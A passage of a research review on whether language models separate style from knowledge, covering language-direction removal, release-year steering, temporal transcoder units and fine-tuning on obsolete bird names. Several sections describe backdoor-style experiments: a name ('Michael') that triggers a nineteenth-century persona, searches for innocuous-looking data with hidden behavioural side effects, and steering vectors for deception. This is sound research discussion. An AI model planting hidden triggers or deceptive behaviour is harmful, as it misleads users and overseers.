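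The mathematics test has 250 problems in each language, so Qwen's gain is 26 more correct answers out of 2,750. Some of the large relative changes are also small in absolute terms. For example, one model doubled its score in Swahili from 3.2% to 6.4%.

Zhao and colleagues report two baseline results for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the differences between them give an idea of the noise. Its average in mathematics was 56.4% and 55.8%, and its Japanese scores differed by 3.6 points. A one-point gain in a single model is therefore weak evidence of improvement. But average accuracy rose for every model on every test, which would be unlikely by chance even though the models answered the same questions.

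Zhao and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with removing random directions. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tests the opposite operation, adding a language vector, and includes a similar control. On the same mathematics test, models scored 65.87% with vectors for the language of the question and 62.43% with random vectors of the same length, so the direction seems to matter. But these results suggest that adding a language vector can help with mathematics, while Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening the language part made mathematics worse. The two set-ups differ, and neither result shows that weakening the language part always helps.

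### Separation or a switch to English?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can separate reasoning from language, but their plots suggest that removing the language directions may instead shift the model towards English. When they removed these directions from Qwen2.5-7B, the activations for other languages moved towards the English ones, which hardly moved. Even the Chinese activations moved towards English, although Qwen's training data contained a great deal of Chinese.

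The geometry helps explain this. Removing every language direction would put the averages for all 11 languages at the same point. If English barely moves, that point must be close to the English average. The model could therefore be reasoning in English, its strongest language, when it appears to reason without a language. Qwen2.5-7B solved 92.4% of the mathematics problems in English and 16.8% in Swahili, so even a small move towards English should help with Swahili.

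With the language part restored in the higher layers, the share of mathematics answers in the language of the question rose from 79.8% to 84.4%, so the model didn't improve by writing more of its answers in English. Any switch to English must have happened inside the model.

The results for English questions are harder to explain, because a switch to English can't help with a question already in English. English scores on the commonsense test rose in nine of the ten models and fell in none. The average gain was 2.3 points, close to the 2.9 points for all languages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that every language, including English, interferes with reasoning, but this fits poorly with a plot in which the English activations hardly moved. Perhaps editing the last token also helps for some reason unrelated to language, such as a change in how the model formats its answers. A control with random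 directions would help test this.

The experiment does show that models can solve these problems with a weaker language signal at one token in the middle layers. This is some evidence of separation, but historical knowledge is a harder case because the right answer to a medical question depends on the century, while a mathematics problem has the same answer in every language.

A closer comparison would use questions whose answers depend on where the speaker lives. Someone who asks in Japanese which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 119, while an American needs 911. If the model answered 911 in fluent Japanese after the language directions were removed, those directions would have carried knowledge about the speaker as well as grammar and vocabulary.

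Removing surface form can also make a model revert to its default, which seems to be English for languages and would presumably be the present for historical periods. If researchers erased archaic style from a model's activations, the model might drift towards modern knowledge as well as modern wording. This would look like entanglement between style and knowledge even if the default were the only cause. An and colleagues edited the steering vector rather than the activations, so this problem applies less directly to the small average increase in leakage they found.

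### Steering release dates

Dates can also change while the wording stays modern. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B represents the release years of songs, films and books. The data were 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020, each given as a short phrase such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". Modell fitted the method on half of the works and tested it on the other half. The phrases contain no "thou" or long s, so a vector built from them cannot pick up those markers of older text.

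Modell looked for smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation could predict. One function might be high for the 1970s and low for other decades, for example. For each function $f_k$, a regression then found the direction $u_k$ along which the activations changed with it. Three functions and their directions give a curve through activation space:

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + u_3 f_3(z)$$

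Here $z$ is the year, so each year has its own steering vector. To make the model date a song to 1985, Modell added $100\,\phi(1985)$ to the activation at the last token of the song's title. Modell measured success by the probability that the model then completed a prompt about the release date with a year between 1983 and 1987.

The steering experiment used 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. Modell tried every layer with every target year, for a total of 2,240 interventions per work. Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on when the work came out. Its effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and disappeared by layer 20. The target year also mattered a lot, and steering towards the 1950s made the model less likely to give a valid year. Modell describes the interventions as "having some success".

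The vector changed the activation at the title, not where the model outputs the year, so it couldn't work simply by making the digits of 1985 more likely at that position. Later layers had to carry the information from the title to the answer. This may also explain why steering fails in the upper layers, since the model has probably already retrieved the date from the title by then.

Modell's result is good evidence that a model can represent dates apart from archaic wording. It also rests on far more data than the spline in the era study, which passes through only four periods. But it concerns the date of the subject being discussed, while an era vector is supposed to change the date of the speaker. These dates can differ, since someone in 2026 can discuss a song from 1955 and still know about everyday things that didn't exist then.

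The test also checks only the year. It doesn't show whether a model steered to place "Bohemian Rhapsody" in 1955 would also change its account of how Queen recorded the song or which singers influenced it. If only the year changes, the curve affects a label but not the rest of the model's knowledge.

Taking out old wording doesn't make the date independent of everything else, either. Modell's statistical model writes an activation as a sum,

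$$a = \phi(z) + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is everything apart from the date, and assumes that $z$ and the content behind $\eta$ are independent. Real works violate this assumption. Hip-hop didn't exist in 1950, so a direction for the 1980s and 1990s could contain some hip-hop, just as a direction for Old English can contain sermons. Extending the curve to 1600 would also bring back the spelling, because an early edition of *Hamlet* has the title *The Tragicall Historie of Hamlet*. Researchers would have to modernise such titles first.

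### Units that respond to a year

Researchers can also study time in modern wording by using facts that change from year to year. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) asked models about politics, sport and culture, including who won a particular music award. They asked each question with a year, with a word such as "recently", and with no mention of time.

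Govindan and colleagues used transcoders to find the parts of the model that handle dates. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates how one of the model's small networks transforms its input, using many units of which only a few are active at once. The researchers traced which units influenced the answer from the positions of the tokens that spell out the year. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion parameters, they found 31 units that mattered for every year from 2020 to 2024, mostly in layers 4 to 7. Other units responded mainly to a single year.

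They then reversed the sign of the 31 units and more than doubled their values, which is more drastic than switching them off. The F1 score measures how far the model's answer overlaps with the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions about 2020, the scores were:

| Condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| Question names the year | 0.908 |
| Question names the year, 31 random units altered | 0.736 |
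| Question refers to recent events without a year | 0.514 |
| Question names the year, 31 time units altered | 0.381 |

Altering the time units did much more damage than altering random ones in Gemma, but hardly more in Qwen3-4B. Averaged over the five years, Qwen's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.43 with the time units altered, and to 0.46 in a control that altered units unrelated to time. Altering the time units also lowered Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 0.515 to 0.310. Much of the damage in Qwen therefore had nothing to do with dates.

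Strengthening a year's own units worked less well than removing the general time units. Govindan and colleagues took questions about recent events, identified about 40 units for the target year and multiplied their activity by roughly five. For 2020, Gemma's F1 score rose from 0.071 to 0.177, while writing the year in the question instead gave 0.351. For 2024, the score rose only from 0.081 to 0.093, compared with 0.148 for writing the year. They suggest that the word "recently" was still biasing the model towards its usual answer, and that adding the year at nearly every token may have disrupted its processing.

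The 31 units may hold the model's sense of time, or they may only help it read the digits of a year. Govindan and colleagues looked for them at the tokens of the year, and the descriptions of these units include "four-digit numbers representing years". If altering them just stops the model from reading the date, the experiment removed a surface feature, the digits. Questions that give the date in another way, such as "in the first year of the Covid pandemic", could separate the two explanations.

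Some of the year-specific units represent more than digits. One responds to language about the coronavirus pandemic, and another to terms about the stock market and the economy. Govindan and colleagues also prompted Gemma with people, places and events from particular years, and these tended to activate the units for the matching period. So the model seems to represent 2020 partly through what happened in it. The same may be true of 1650. In that case, some of the period knowledge in an era vector wouldn't depend on old spelling, but the date wouldn't have a single, pure direction either.

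### Training on old bird names

The opposite experiment adds old words with almost no other content. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues write in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the model then adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona, and that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

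Clarke and colleagues themselves produced a strong effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, by adding modern bird names to the training data. They put the name Michael before each request that had an old bird name as its answer. Requests from James or Alice had answers from the same book that are still in use. They then asked ten general questions, and another language model judged whether each answer showed a nineteenth-century persona:

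| Training data | Persona rate when the question mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 600 old names | At most 10.0% in either model |
| 600 old names and 20,000 modern names | 71.9% in Qwen, 77.3% in Gemma |
| 100 old names, with the same total number of examples | 7.7% in Gemma |

The persona rarely appeared when the question used other names. Clarke and colleagues found that their judge was lenient, so the true rates may be lower, but leniency wouldn't explain such a large difference between Michael and Alice.

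They explain the effect of the modern names with reasoning similar to the argument for balanced contrast data. If every training example combines a request for a bird, the name Michael and an old answer, the data don't show which part of the request goes with the old answer. By default the model links the persona mainly to requests for birds, so the persona doesn't appear when Michael asks about something else. Bird requests without Michael, answered with modern names, show that the subject isn't the reason for the old answers. Clarke and colleagues got the highest persona rate when the modern names referred to the same species as the old ones, which kept the subject fixed and changed only the name. General instructions used in place of the modern bird names had no effect.

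### Is an old bird name style or knowledge?

An old bird name counts as style because replacing it with the species' current name doesn't change the claim, whereas replacing "phlogiston" with a modern term would.

But it isn't style in the same way as "thou" either. The old name "Swallow-tailed Hawk" and the current name "Sharp-shinned Hawk" have similar spelling and grammar, and both come from the same book. Nothing on the surface shows that one has gone out of use, so a model can treat the first name as old only if it has learned something about when people used it.

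The bird names suggest that style and knowledge can be linked without sharing a direction. The model may infer the date from a word and then draw on what it knows about that date. "Thou" in an era vector could work the same way. Removing it would take away a clue to the period, and the model might return to modern answers even though its knowledge of the seventeenth century was intact.

The persona rate can't show how much of the change was in the model's knowledge. An answer in ornate Victorian prose and an answer in plain English that calls the telegraph a recent invention could both count as nineteenth-century, but only the second shows a change in what the model treats as known. Scoring style and knowledge separately, as Underwood and colleagues do in Chronologic, would make the result much more informative.

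Old words don't always have this effect. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes attempts to produce similar changes by putting examples in the prompt, without training. This worked for some personas in models such as Llama 3.3 70B, but a list of old bird names didn't make those models respond as if they were in the nineteenth century.

Training a model on old ideas can fail to produce old beliefs. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) compared a model not trained on astronomy with a version fine-tuned on texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Geocentric content appeared in 3.3% of answers without the fine-tuning and 1.9% with it. The fine-tuned model's answers were more qualified and scholastic, but no more committed to geocentrism. The difference in percentages is weak evidence because it is small and some of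 the sample answers are partly incoherent. Still, the training texts had both the style and the beliefs of the period, and the model seems to have picked up mainly the style.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in other contexts. The search found 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours, and many of the effects carried over to other model families, so the bird names are not an isolated case. The strongest current models predicted the side effects better than people did, which suggests that a person's sense of what is "only style" is a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

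### Dispositions and facts

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, argue that steering can change a model's disposition and manner but can't supply facts. They built difference-of-means vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and added them at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the behaviour. For comparison, Bas and Novak also asked the same model to play each role in an ordinary prompt. The average scores for four of their five categories were:

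| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that answering as an extravert only requires a change of tone, while answering as Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work. Adding a vector doesn't make the model recall those facts if nothing in the prompt does. The fifth category, style and format, had mixed results. Steering produced double spacing but was often worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

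The scores are weaker evidence for this explanation than they appear, because the experiment included no fact check. The judge scored how much an answer resembled Marie Curie, so a low score could come from missing biographical details, the wrong tone or broken sentences. Broken sentences are a plausible cause, since coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steered answers were also much less relevant to the question.

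The pirate result doesn't fit the explanation very well. Pirate speech is mostly vocabulary, which most definitions count as style, yet prompting beat steering there by more than 20 points. The order of the categories also depends on the steering strength. When Bas and Novak compared scores at the best strength for each behaviour, types of person had some of the highest scores and personality traits peaked lower. Only public figures did badly in both comparisons.

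The other experiments fit a modest version of the claim. Removing language directions added no mathematical knowledge to Qwen, so any real improvement must have come from better use of the knowledge it already had. Govindan and colleagues could disrupt the recall of facts from 2020 by altering a few units, but strengthening the units for that year helped less than writing "2020" in the question. The model can use a year in the prompt to retrieve facts, just as it can use the name Marie Curie.

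In Modell's release-date experiment, a vector did change the model's answer to a factual question, which is a counterexample to the stronger claim that vectors can't do this. The vector didn't supply new knowledge, because the model already represented years and the new date was usually false. But the result suggests that Bas and Novak's method may have been too weak to change factual content. Modell fitted the curve to nearly 15,000 works, while each of Bas and Novak's vectors came from 200 examples. Modell's steering also lost most of its effect after layer 15, the only layer that Bas and Novak tried. The two experiments used different Llama models, so the layers may not correspond exactly, but the Marie Curie test is worth repeating at an earlier layer.

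The bird-name experiment used training rather than steering, but it may explain how a change in disposition can look like a change in knowledge. A list of 208 birds contains no information about telegraphs or medicine, so whatever the model says about these subjects in its new persona must come from what it had learned before. The training changed which part of that knowledge the model used.

An era vector could work the same way, in which case it would be better at keeping the telephone out of an answer than at supplying the name of a seventeenth-century physician, especially one the model rarely mentions. A prompt that names people and books from the period could complement a vector that discourages later ones.
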